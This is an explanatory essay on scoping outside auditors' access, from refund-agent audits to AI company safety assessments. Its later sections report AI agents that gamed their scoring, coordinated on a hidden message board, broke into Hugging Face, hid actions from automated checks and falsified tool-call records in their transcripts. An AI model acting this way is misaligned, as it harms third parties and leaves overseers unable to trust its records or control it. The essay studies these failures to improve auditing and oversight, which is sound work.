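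A five-day grant usually consists of many shorter credentials. Amazon's cloud service lets a role's temporary credentials last from 15 minutes to 12 hours, and the auditor's software can fetch new ones while the grant is in force. Suppose the shop issues one-hour credentials, a thief copies one at 14:00, and the shop cancels the grant at 14:10. The stolen credential stops working by 15:00. A week-long credential would work until Friday evening unless every service also checked a list of cancellations.

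### Purpose-based access control

An expiry time limits how long the auditor has access, but not what the access is used for. In *Purpose based access control for privacy protection in relational database systems*, Byun and Li (2008) describe how a database could enforce limits on purpose. They arrange purposes in a tree, with the most general at the top. At the shop, "any business purpose" might branch into "marketing" and "refund audit", and "refund audit" into the three refund rules. Each piece of data has two labels, one for allowed purposes and one for forbidden purposes.

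Anyone who queries the database has to state a purpose, p. Let A be the allowed purposes together with everything below them in the tree. Let F be the forbidden purposes together with everything above or below them. The database releases the data only if

p ∈ A and p ∉ F

Suppose the shop labels customers' complaints as allowed for any business purpose but forbidden for marketing. A query for the refund audit passes, because "refund audit" lies below "any business purpose" and is neither above nor below "marketing". A marketing query fails, and so does a query for "any business purpose", because that purpose includes marketing. If the delivery date is allowed only for rule 2, an auditor working on rule 3 can't read it.

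The database applies this test by rewriting each query so that the answer leaves out any data that fails. The shop can label a whole table, a column, a row or a single cell, so it can respect one customer's objection without withholding everyone's records.

The stated purpose is the weak point. The database can check whether the auditor's role permits the purpose "rule 3", but an auditor could state that purpose and then use the answer to count how often each customer shops. No database can detect this misuse, because it happens after the data has left.

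### One grant for the refund agent

The table shows a grant for the claim about rule 3.

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Did every refund paid with the agent's key from 2 to 8 March 2026 go to the account that paid for the order? |
| Records | 6,003 ledger entries: refund number, order number, time, and a code for the paying and the receiving account |
| Approval | The shop's data protection officer |
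| Credential | One named auditor, read-only, renewed every hour |
| Workspace | Search and calculation allowed; downloads and printing blocked |
| Query log | Copied to an outside witness every hour; closed to the shop's managers until the reading ends |
| Time | Monday 16 March, 09:00, to Friday 20 March, 18:00 |
| Renewal | Up to five more working days, for a written reason |
| End | The shop erases the workspace 30 days after the report; the auditor keeps the results and the record fingerprints |

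The payment service should compute the codes that replace card numbers and send them straight to the auditor. It holds both account numbers if the customer originally paid through it. If the shop computed the codes, it could give two different cards the same code and make a misdirected refund look correct.

Five days is ample for rule 3, because a program can compare 6,003 pairs of codes in seconds. If the auditor also wants to read the transcripts of the random sample of 300 runs, at ten minutes each, the work takes 50 hours. One person working eight hours a day from Monday to Friday has 40 hours, enough for 240 transcripts. If all 240 comply, the upper bound on the violation rate is 1.24%, compared with 0.99% if all 300 are read and comply. (This assumes the auditor reads them in random order and stops because time runs out, not because the results look good.) To finish the sample, the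 auditor needs either a second reader or a two-day renewal, and should work this out before agreeing to the dates.

The auditor will probably also find something the question doesn't cover. For example, to find out who ordered the three payments missing from the agent's log, the auditor needs the shop's staff login records, which are outside the grant. A good agreement lets the auditor submit a new, narrow question, such as which program or person used the key in those three minutes, and requires the shop to answer within a day or two. If the shop refuses, the auditor reports the refusal along with the three payments.

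### What software can enforce

Software can enforce some of these limits, while the others depend on people keeping their promises.

| Limit | Software can | The contract has to |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Refuse the credential after Friday, 18:00 | Forbid later use of what the auditor remembers or wrote down |
| Purpose | Release only the fields labelled for rule 3 | Forbid using those fields for anything else |
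| Person | Require the auditor's own device and a second proof of identity | Forbid letting a colleague read over the auditor's shoulder |
| Copying | Block downloads and printing | Forbid photographing the screen |
| Deletion | Erase the workspace | Require the auditor to erase copies held elsewhere |
| Full disclosure | Show which records the shop released | Forbid the shop to hold back relevant ones |

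Only the last row of the table restricts the shop being audited. Software is good at restricting the auditor but does little to restrict the shop, so the auditor's rights to get more time, ask further questions and publish depend entirely on the contract or the law.

Contractual limits also continue after an assessor's credentials expire. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) forbid outside assessors from using confidential information for anything except their work for OpenAI. One excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets.

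EU law has a similar procedure. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, researchers can request internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to study systemic risks. A national regulator vets the researchers, who must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data and need it for the stated purpose, and commit to publishing their results free of charge. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, and can do so only because it doesn't have the data or because access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides. The article doesn't cover a shop's refund agent, but an audit of one could follow the same model, with someone other than the company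 ruling on the company's objections.

### What AI companies have agreed to

AI companies and outside assessors have negotiated their own versions of this procedure. Most are for assessing whether models are safe, rather than whether an agent followed a policy in a given week, but the companies and assessors have to settle the same points. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, examined whether agents working inside those companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

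OpenAI then admitted embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access to its internal systems and staff. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for covert misbehaviour, described its part. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* relayed further details from TechCrunch. Transluce published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

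| | METR, four companies | Apollo Research, OpenAI | Transluce, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Four-week assessment window, 16 February to 16 March 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Question | Could internal agents start a rogue deployment and keep it going? | Do models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and would their reasoning give it away? | How well do OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking? |
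| Data | Each company's most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning; non-public information on capabilities, use and monitoring | Code, datasets, training results and intermediate versions of models, for agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests; many past transcripts |
| Redaction | Companies could redact any non-public information about themselves | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information |
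| Publication | No company approval needed | Two public reports, which explain the limits on the work | Transluce controls the text but can't publish results on internal-only models |

The other two agreements differ more in purpose. METR will look for misaligned behaviour, which goes against what the developers intended, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the terms at length, METR can set its own priorities within that run. It gets the run's transcripts, monitoring records and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. OpenAI has therefore chosen what METR can sample from, and if METR finds no misaligned behaviour, that result will apply only to this run. A second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring still depends on agreement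 about its scope.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. It will help monitor and debug training, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's researchers are the "primary audience" for its work. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its task is closer to consulting than auditing.

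Anthropic has two kinds of arrangement with outside auditors. In one, METR has reviewed several of the company's risk reports, which argue that certain risks from its models are low. For the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received an unredacted copy, reviewed the 11 February version and a 3 March revision, and published both reviews with an appendix on how they differed. METR (2026) did the same for the section on automated research in a second report, for which Anthropic also supplied non-public materials, and told readers to rely on the review of the original text. By comparing both versions, readers can see which objections Anthropic met by changing the report. METR published two more reviews in October and November, both of Anthropic's August report. Each review examines a claim that Anthropic framed, so it could also miss a risk that Anthropic left out of its report.

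The other kind is embedded access. Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to give independent evaluators employee-level access, and RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI шукає загрози у власному ШІ* reports that it has given this to METR's researchers. If so, it is the broadest access in the group. But "employee-level" describes only what evaluators can see, not how long they stay, what the company may redact or who approves the report. Employees also can't usually publish what they find.

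#### People and payment

Apollo Research may talk only to employees OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches the evaluators, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish information from a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

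An auditor would want to corroborate an employee's remark anyway, since the employee may be mistaken. The rule about unapproved employees is harder to defend, because anyone who wants to report a problem must let the company know first. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly over how they shared information in an outside safety collaboration, and Mowshowitz argues that this may deter others. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, employees will probably think of them when deciding whether to speak to an evaluator.

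OpenAI also has to approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. In 2025, OpenAI said it offered compensation to all its outside assessors and never made payment depend on the results.

#### The right to publish

The 2025 contracts required OpenAI's written approval before an assessor published anything. They also made their terms confidential, so an assessor couldn't freely explain what OpenAI had withheld. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated the model GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff still had to approve the published account.

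In its four-company pilot, METR gave the companies no such right over the public report. It showed them a draft a week before the planned publication date as a courtesy, and made only minor edits. Apollo Research obtained what it calls "meta-transparency" rights, which let it explain the conditions and limits of its work in public. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. These terms improve on those of 2025 because readers can discount an assessor's conclusions if they know what evidence was missing.

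A larger gap in the pilot was that any company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its non-public information. Four companies appear in the report, and readers cannot tell whether a fifth joined and left. METR also mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it admits it sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It attributes some of these choices to its need for good relations with the companies. Even so, METR published its conclusion that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not highly robust ones. None of the companies can have welcomed that finding, so the terms did not prevent METR from publishing unfavorable results.

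### METR's October proposal

In October 2026, METR proposed a more ambitious alignment assessment: a broad survey of misalignment at a developer, meant to establish the worst outcomes the developer's agents could plausibly cause. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR wants outside researchers to have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", including the code that trains the models and the company's simulation tools. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

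An assessor's access determines what they can find out. Transcripts show what a model did. With checkpoints, an assessor can give the same task to earlier and later versions of the model to find out when a behaviour appeared. To learn why, the assessor may have to change the training, for example by removing a reward that favours hiding mistakes, and rerun part of it. That requires the training code and a lot of computing capacity. An assessor with only transcripts can report that a model concealed an error, but has to guess at the cause.

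The proposal is much closer to a research programme than to the refund audit, in which the auditor needs a few fields and a ledger. Access is also much harder to limit by purpose, because a task like "Find the worst this model might do" doesn't specify which database fields to release. An assessor with such a task needs broad access at first and can narrow it only after learning something, while most companies would rather start with narrow access and widen it later. In a footnote to its November announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that METR's agreed scope is "less expansive" than the proposal.

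### Whether narrow access hides what matters

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" on 12 September. The company's announcements later that month were vaguer. *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) describes a promise of assessment during training as well as before launch, with no partner or access terms. When the terms came in November, Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

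Companies have good reasons for some of the limits. An assessor holding secrets from several AI developers is an attractive target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Training code is among the most valuable things an AI company owns, and transcripts from real use can contain customers' private messages. Outside assessments also take staff time, and METR thanked employees at all four companies for their substantial effort on its pilot.

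These reasons justify some restrictions better than others. Security is a reason to require company devices and an on-site room, and to ban copying. Trade secrets are a reason to redact a report before it is published, and privacy is a reason to remove names from transcripts before anyone reads them. None of these reasons justifies letting the company choose the question or requiring evaluators to tell it which employees have approached them.

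The strongest criticism is about which questions were chosen. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which an ordinary auditor would check first. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Employees often mention a problem to one another long before anyone writes it into a safety document. Slack messages also include much that is private or irrelevant, so a search limited to named topics would be more reasonable than unrestricted reading.

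Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that a truly independent investigation would not let the company have the final say on much of the subject matter. Mikita Balesni, one of the three dismissed researchers, recalled asking colleagues why auditors still had to negotiate for small improvements after Altman's promise. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more employees. OpenAI's point about standards is fair, but it doesn't explain why the terms fell short of the company's public promise.

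By early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed over the scope of Apollo's assignment. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. In Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026), an OpenAI employee answers that this part is the complete training history of a frontier model. Both accounts are second-hand, and outsiders can't tell which is right without the text of the agreement. The two sides could have avoided some of the disagreement by publishing a list of the models, periods and claims that the access covers, as the grant for the refund agent does.

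Access can also fail if it doesn't cover the version customers receive. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute couldn't verify the final configuration. OpenAI said its own tests had confirmed that the final safeguards worked, but the institute couldn't independently confirm this.

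Auditors can find weaknesses in a short window, but ruling out serious ones takes far longer. METR's red-teamers, who look for weaknesses by attacking a system, spent three weeks on Anthropic's internal monitoring in the spring of 2026, and in October METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. They found at least several new vulnerabilities in each exercise. Transluce's pilot lasted six weeks, while the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site. Because one working attack proves that a weakness exists, a short window matters most to an assessor who wants to report that there were no serious weaknesses.

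An honest audit opinion can reflect how thorough the audit was. AVERI, an organisation founded in January 2026 that develops methods for auditing AI companies, defined four "AI Assurance Levels" in its founding framework and argued that credible audits depend on deep access, according to MINT Research. These levels could stop a company from presenting a brief, narrow review as a thorough one, provided the auditor assigns the level, not the company.

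### Extensions, wider questions and withheld evidence

The parties can limit access at the start and still let the auditor follow the evidence. They could give the auditor a right to one extension of fixed length if records arrive late or take longer to read than planned. Without that right, an auditee could use up most of a five-day window by delivering the transcripts on the fourth day. The parties could also open the window only once the records are complete, so that late delivery doesn't shorten the auditor's time.

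A power to widen the scope is harder to agree on, because a company can't know in advance what it is accepting. The parties can make this power more acceptable by specifying what must happen before the auditor can use it. At the shop, the auditor might gain access to staff login records only for payments that appear in the ledger but not in the agent's log. For the three unexplained payments, the auditor would see only a few minutes of those records. At an AI company, a flagged attempt to disable monitoring could similarly give the auditor access to the transcripts of related runs.

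Someone also has to decide disputes over whether to widen an auditor's access. Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides. If OpenAI refuses, Transluce can appeal to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted findings. A committee outside day-to-day management is a better judge than the manager whose work is under review, but it still belongs to the organisation being assessed. Under the Digital Services Act, an outside regulator decides, and a private agreement could give that role to an arbitrator both sides accept beforehand.

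OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a weakness that others could exploit, but it needs an end date. Otherwise, a company could postpone an embarrassing report by never finishing the repair.

The report should also give the amount of evidence withheld, because the missing evidence can change the result. Suppose the shop withholds 10 of the 300 sampled transcripts as trade secrets, and the auditor finds nothing wrong in the other 290. Readers told only about the 290 will conclude that the violation rate is below about 1%. If the auditor counts the 10 as violations, as the Irish edition of ISA 530 requires when no other evidence is adequate, the upper bound rises to about 5.6%, or 560 bad runs a week. The shop may have had a sound reason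 for withholding all 10, but readers need to know about them to see how much the lower figure depends on trusting the shop.

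## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can exploit a given software weakness. OpenAI intended them to work in isolation, but from 8 July about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up inside one of its systems. Many had tasks that were impossible as set, so they worked together on ways to fool the program that scored them. On 11 July, about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scoring worked. Hugging Face cut off their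 access two days later. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI took at least a week to realise its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

OpenAI then let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examine the agents' records. The three researchers published their findings on 26 August, with a detailed account of what evidence they received, when they received it and what they lacked, so outsiders can study the investigation as well as the attack.

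### METR's framework and the agreed terms

In late July, METR had set out how companies should investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder's summary, investigators should first establish what happened: which models took part, under what conditions and safeguards, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have done worse in other circumstances. Investigators should then look for the cause in the model's training and judge whether the developer's planned remedy would remove it.

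METR wanted investigators to be able to run the models, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, it also suggested removing parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changed. METR expected all this to take weeks or months, but thought a narrower investigation could give the public basic facts sooner.

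The agreement of 29 July was for a narrower investigation. It allowed the researchers to answer seven questions.

| Agreed question | Answer in brief |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend to release them? | A research model not meant for release (about 95%) and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public (about 5%) |
| What were the agents' instructions? | To solve ExploitGym tasks using only the intended weakness; other agents later sent them requests |
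| What was the sequence of events? | Message board from 8 July, attack from 11 July, decline from 12 July as many runs ended |
| How did the agents reason? | Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined to help the group learn about the scoring |
| Did they try to conceal their actions? | Often from automated checks, rarely from people |
| Did they work together? | Yes, on large projects with coordinators who assigned work |
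| Did the test itself contribute? | Yes; an estimated 30–40% of its target programs were impossible to exploit as intended |

The first six questions have close counterparts in METR's framework. OpenAI asked for the seventh and had a stake in the answer, because a faulty test explains part of the behaviour without reference to how OpenAI trained its models.

The agreement excluded everything else, so the researchers couldn't examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, or how the behaviour arose in training. They also couldn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs.

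OpenAI also set the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, but virtually all the transcripts the researchers reviewed were from 7 July or later. OpenAI's account of the incident covers a longer period. Shivam writes in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that OpenAI found agents had begun leaving notes for one another during training in May. The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* highlights OpenAI's admission that one of its teams saw agents using a message board in late May and decided neither to intervene nor to tell senior staff. An auditor would want to know why the team made that decision, but the question fell outside both the dates and the list of subjects.

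OpenAI also let the researchers read the logs only in its offices, and at first invited them for just two days, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a reprint of a New York Times story. They eventually spent six days there over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no fee, but OpenAI gave it free credits for using its models, and the team used about $400,000 worth.

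The team couldn't question the research model behind 95% of the activity. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The team also had no direct access to OpenAI's data systems, so they had to ask OpenAI to extract each dataset. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published account, apart from the general scope and terms of the work.

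### How the evidence grew

On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 80 selected transcripts and a partial copy of the message board. The researchers asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, a full copy of the board. The full copy contained 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, which the team reduced to roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. In their first draft, sent to OpenAI on 1 August, the researchers wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions because they didn't know how complete the data was.

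OpenAI had chosen these 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses. This is a good way to find agents that took part in the break-in. But the attack grew out of earlier projects to cheat the scoring, and the search could miss agents that contributed to those.

On 3 August, the researchers proposed a broader set of data but offered to go ahead with what they had if they could describe its limits. OpenAI chose the second option because collecting the rest would take much longer. During the second visit, the researchers decoded many of the shared files and began tracing messages to the agents that had written them. Of 100 messages they drew at random, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they matched only three of those 15 to agents in their transcripts.

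Three out of 15 is 20%, but with such a small sample the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI searched again and traced six to their writers. It then repeated the check on about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack, and traced 25% of them. Allowing for some missed matches, OpenAI estimated that the dataset contained roughly 30% of the activity.

The researchers had meanwhile submitted a second draft warning that their transcripts covered only a minority of the attack. OpenAI invited them back to examine a larger collection, and this time they specified what they would need in order to verify that it was complete. They received 1,196 transcripts from 7 to 13 July, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. Some of these were among the first 285, so the final total was about 1,300.

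| Visit | Evidence in hand | What the researchers learned |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285 selected transcripts by the end; 1.2 million board entries, received on the last day | A first picture of the attack, with no confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same data, with time to decode files and trace messages | The main types of message, and that most of the attack was missing from the transcripts |
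| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts in total | The order of the agents' joint projects, who led them, and that some agents had falsified parts of their transcripts |

Without enough context, the researchers misread the word "PHASEONE", which occurred throughout the messages, as a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned only on the third visit that it was a name, usually that of an agent that had given out hundreds of assignments, and about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Cotra told the New York Times, whose story The Indian Express reprinted, that the team learned how the agents had organised themselves only on its last day in the building.

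By the second visit, the researchers had more time, faster access to OpenAI's models and better questions, as well as wider data. For example, they found the falsified records after following up an earlier search for deception that had missed them, and then ran a new search designed to find such records. We can't know how much they would have found in the first 285 transcripts if they had spent all six days on them. But even with more time, they couldn't have recovered the activity of agents whose transcripts they didn't have.

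### Tracing 100 messages to their writers

The researchers repeated the coverage check on the final dataset. They randomly sampled 100 messages written between 7 and 13 July, excluding files. They then had an AI agent search the transcripts for the exact action that produced each message. If the first search failed, the agent tried other methods.

It found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, it found the agent that had probably written the message, or had written a program that posted it, but not the action itself. It couldn't find the writer of the remaining message. (In the appendix's table, the middle group adds up to seven, which makes 101 messages in all, so one of the table's entries is probably a mistake.)

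Wijk and colleagues conclude from this that the agents in their dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board, because they had written 99 of the 100 messages. They also conclude that the transcripts captured only "a bit over 90%" of the activity, because many had gaps. Three of the untraced messages were sent between half an hour and three and a half hours after the agent's transcript broke off. Two others came from a period that was lost from an agent's transcript when its working environment was reset. That agent wrote both messages and remarked in its reasoning that it didn't remember sending them. Using a separate method, the team estimated that resets had erased 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board.

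The refund shop's auditor could run the same check by drawing 100 payments from the payment service's ledger and looking for the run that ordered each one. If the shop had supplied transcripts of the runs behind 99 of them, almost no runs would be missing from the collection. If six of those transcripts stopped before the payment, the auditor would know which runs to ask about but couldn't read why the agent had paid.

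A sample of 100 messages leaves some uncertainty about both figures. One message's writer was missing from the dataset, so the 95% lower bound on the share of messages written by agents in the dataset is about 95.3%. The transcripts recorded the writing of 93 messages, which gives a lower bound of about 87% for the share recorded. The sample also gives more weight to agents that wrote a lot. If 60 agents were missing and had posted only two messages each, they would account for 120 of the 63,000 messages, and a random sample of 100 would contain none of those messages about 83% of the time.

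The check also covers only the board from which the researchers drew the messages. They knew that agents had communicated elsewhere, including through outside services, but their searches suggested that those messages were a small minority of the relevant traffic. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the same internal system. That figure was consistent with what the researchers understood, but they hadn't investigated it carefully.

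The US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) has since written to OpenAI, citing researchers who found a much larger collection of messages, nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggest that OpenAI knew of the site by June and cut off access to it, so most of the posts may predate the week that METR and Redwood studied. If so, the posts don't contradict the coverage figures, but those figures don't describe the agents' unauthorised communication as a whole.

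### Whether the records were genuine

The researchers had to consider that false records could come from either OpenAI or the agents. OpenAI attested that it hadn't redacted the transcripts, and the researchers noticed no sign that it had. They had no earlier fingerprints of the files to check the transcripts against, so they had to rely partly on OpenAI's word.

Agents had deliberately falsified the recorded results of tool calls in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases the researchers found were small tests and easy to recognise. In one, the recorded output was the word "SPOOFTEST". The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the AI system that searched for falsified calls missed several, including one by the agent that had founded the message board.

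The agents wanted to falsify records because they believed a scoring program would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, but OpenAI's version of the test included no such check. They showed little interest in altering their written reasoning, where many discussed the falsification openly. If OpenAI had kept only the tool calls and results, the researchers would have had much more trouble finding the falsification.

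Wijk and colleagues could not rule out subtler falsification, since a good enough forgery would leave no trace in the transcript. They thought it unlikely because agents that moved from crude tests to perfect forgeries would probably have produced some intermediate cases, and the team found none. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on a search known to have missed some of the crude cases.

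The researchers also looked for agents that had deleted or rewritten earlier entries. Many agents tried, but the researchers saw none succeed by 13 July. OpenAI didn't copy the message board until 20 July, however, and by its own account agents had gained administrator rights over the underlying system by the 19th. The researchers had no transcripts of that later intrusion, so they couldn't check whether the agents had used those rights to edit old messages. They doubted it, since the agents had little reason to. If an outside witness had stored a fingerprint of the board on 13 July, the researchers could have checked whether messages posted by then had been changed.

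The transcripts also gave only approximate times for the start and end of each run, and no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct these in the time available. The researchers therefore looked for moments when an agent happened to see the current time, and estimated the times of the actions in between. OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20 tool calls so that the researchers could test this method. The published chronology of the attack depends on these estimates, which were mostly accurate in the test.

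### Delegating the reading to AI

The three researchers had too much evidence to read in full. Even if each of the 1,300 transcripts were only one million tokens long, one person would need about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, to read them all. The researchers had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. They read selected passages and many of the board's messages themselves.

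How fast the team could use the model became one of the more important terms of access. OpenAI first allowed them 40 million tokens a minute, then 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third. If the transcripts averaged five million tokens each, searching all 1,300 for one kind of behaviour would take about 2.7 hours at the first limit and 16 minutes at the last. The team ran twelve such searches, which would have taken more than 32 hours at the first limit, or most of a two-day visit.

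The AI analysts made mistakes that the researchers didn't notice for some time. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked another AI analyst to review the case, it suggested that the third analyst had made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

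Wijk said the dominant problem was that the AI analysis was "very credulous", in a New York Times story that The Indian Express reprinted. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people came from AI searches. An analyst that accepts an agent's account of its own motives will tend to miss deception, so the searches more likely undercounted deception than overcounted it.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The researchers didn't see it lie to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

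The researchers didn't have enough time to check all of the analysts' work. The analysts produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and failed to highlight the most important findings. For three of the twelve searches, the researchers didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis from the final visit. One of these searches concerned how agents evaded security checks, and the published account of it relies on examples from the earlier, smaller dataset. Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but they say the investigation would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time they had.

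### The dispute over independence

Much of the criticism concerned the investigation's scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI had asked the outside investigators to look only at the week from 7 to 13 July, while its own account also covered the periods before and after. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood Research's chief executive, told the New York Times that the investigation had covered only a small part of what happened, and "arguably not even the most important parts", according to the reprint in The Indian Express. He thought the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. His criticism carries some weight because Redwood's chief scientist was one of the three investigators.

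Blumenthal asked OpenAI why it had provided data for such a limited period and whether it had refused any of the investigators' requests. Part of the answer is in the published timeline. OpenAI declined the broader request of 3 August, citing the time it would take, but ten days later it agreed to provide most of what the researchers had asked for.

Other critics argued that the investigation was not independent. OpenAI chose the period, supplied the data and computing, and could redact the result. It could also refuse to invite METR and Redwood next time. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, rejected the idea that commercial secrets require such limits. In the same New York Times story, which The Indian Express reprinted, she pointed out that outside experts get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have intellectual property to protect.

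Wijk and colleagues largely concede that the relationship influenced them. They write that METR's work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that they knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They say these concerns affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their substantive claims about the seven questions. They also credit OpenAI with answering questions openly and providing more data when asked, and consider the exercise an excellent precedent.

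OpenAI commented on the drafts in four rounds, and the researchers changed structure, emphasis and tone as well as correcting mistakes. Their private version contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed 30 in the published one, so the team paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained the main model. Readers can't check the estimate that resets had erased 3–4% of the activity, because OpenAI removed part of the method behind it.

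At the top of the published account, the researchers state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. This gives some protection against misleading redactions, because they could have changed the statement if OpenAI had insisted on hiding something important. But the statement covers only redactions, so readers can't tell from it which criticisms the researchers chose to soften or drop. The researchers admit that their relationship with OpenAI affected some of those choices.

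The criticism of the scope is therefore stronger than the claim that the findings are unreliable. Within the seven questions, the researchers published results that embarrassed OpenAI, including the scale of the agents' cooperation and the falsified records. They also listed what they couldn't investigate. But they had no power to follow the evidence past 13 July or into OpenAI's training. They also didn't check OpenAI's own report, which they hadn't seen before publication. OpenAI used their findings in writing it, so readers can't always treat agreement between the two accounts as independent confirmation.

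### What a single case can establish

This one case shows that a company can select records in a way that looks sensible and still leave out most of the relevant activity, and that agents can falsify the transcripts an auditor will later read. It also shows that outside researchers can find both problems within weeks if the company keeps answering their requests.

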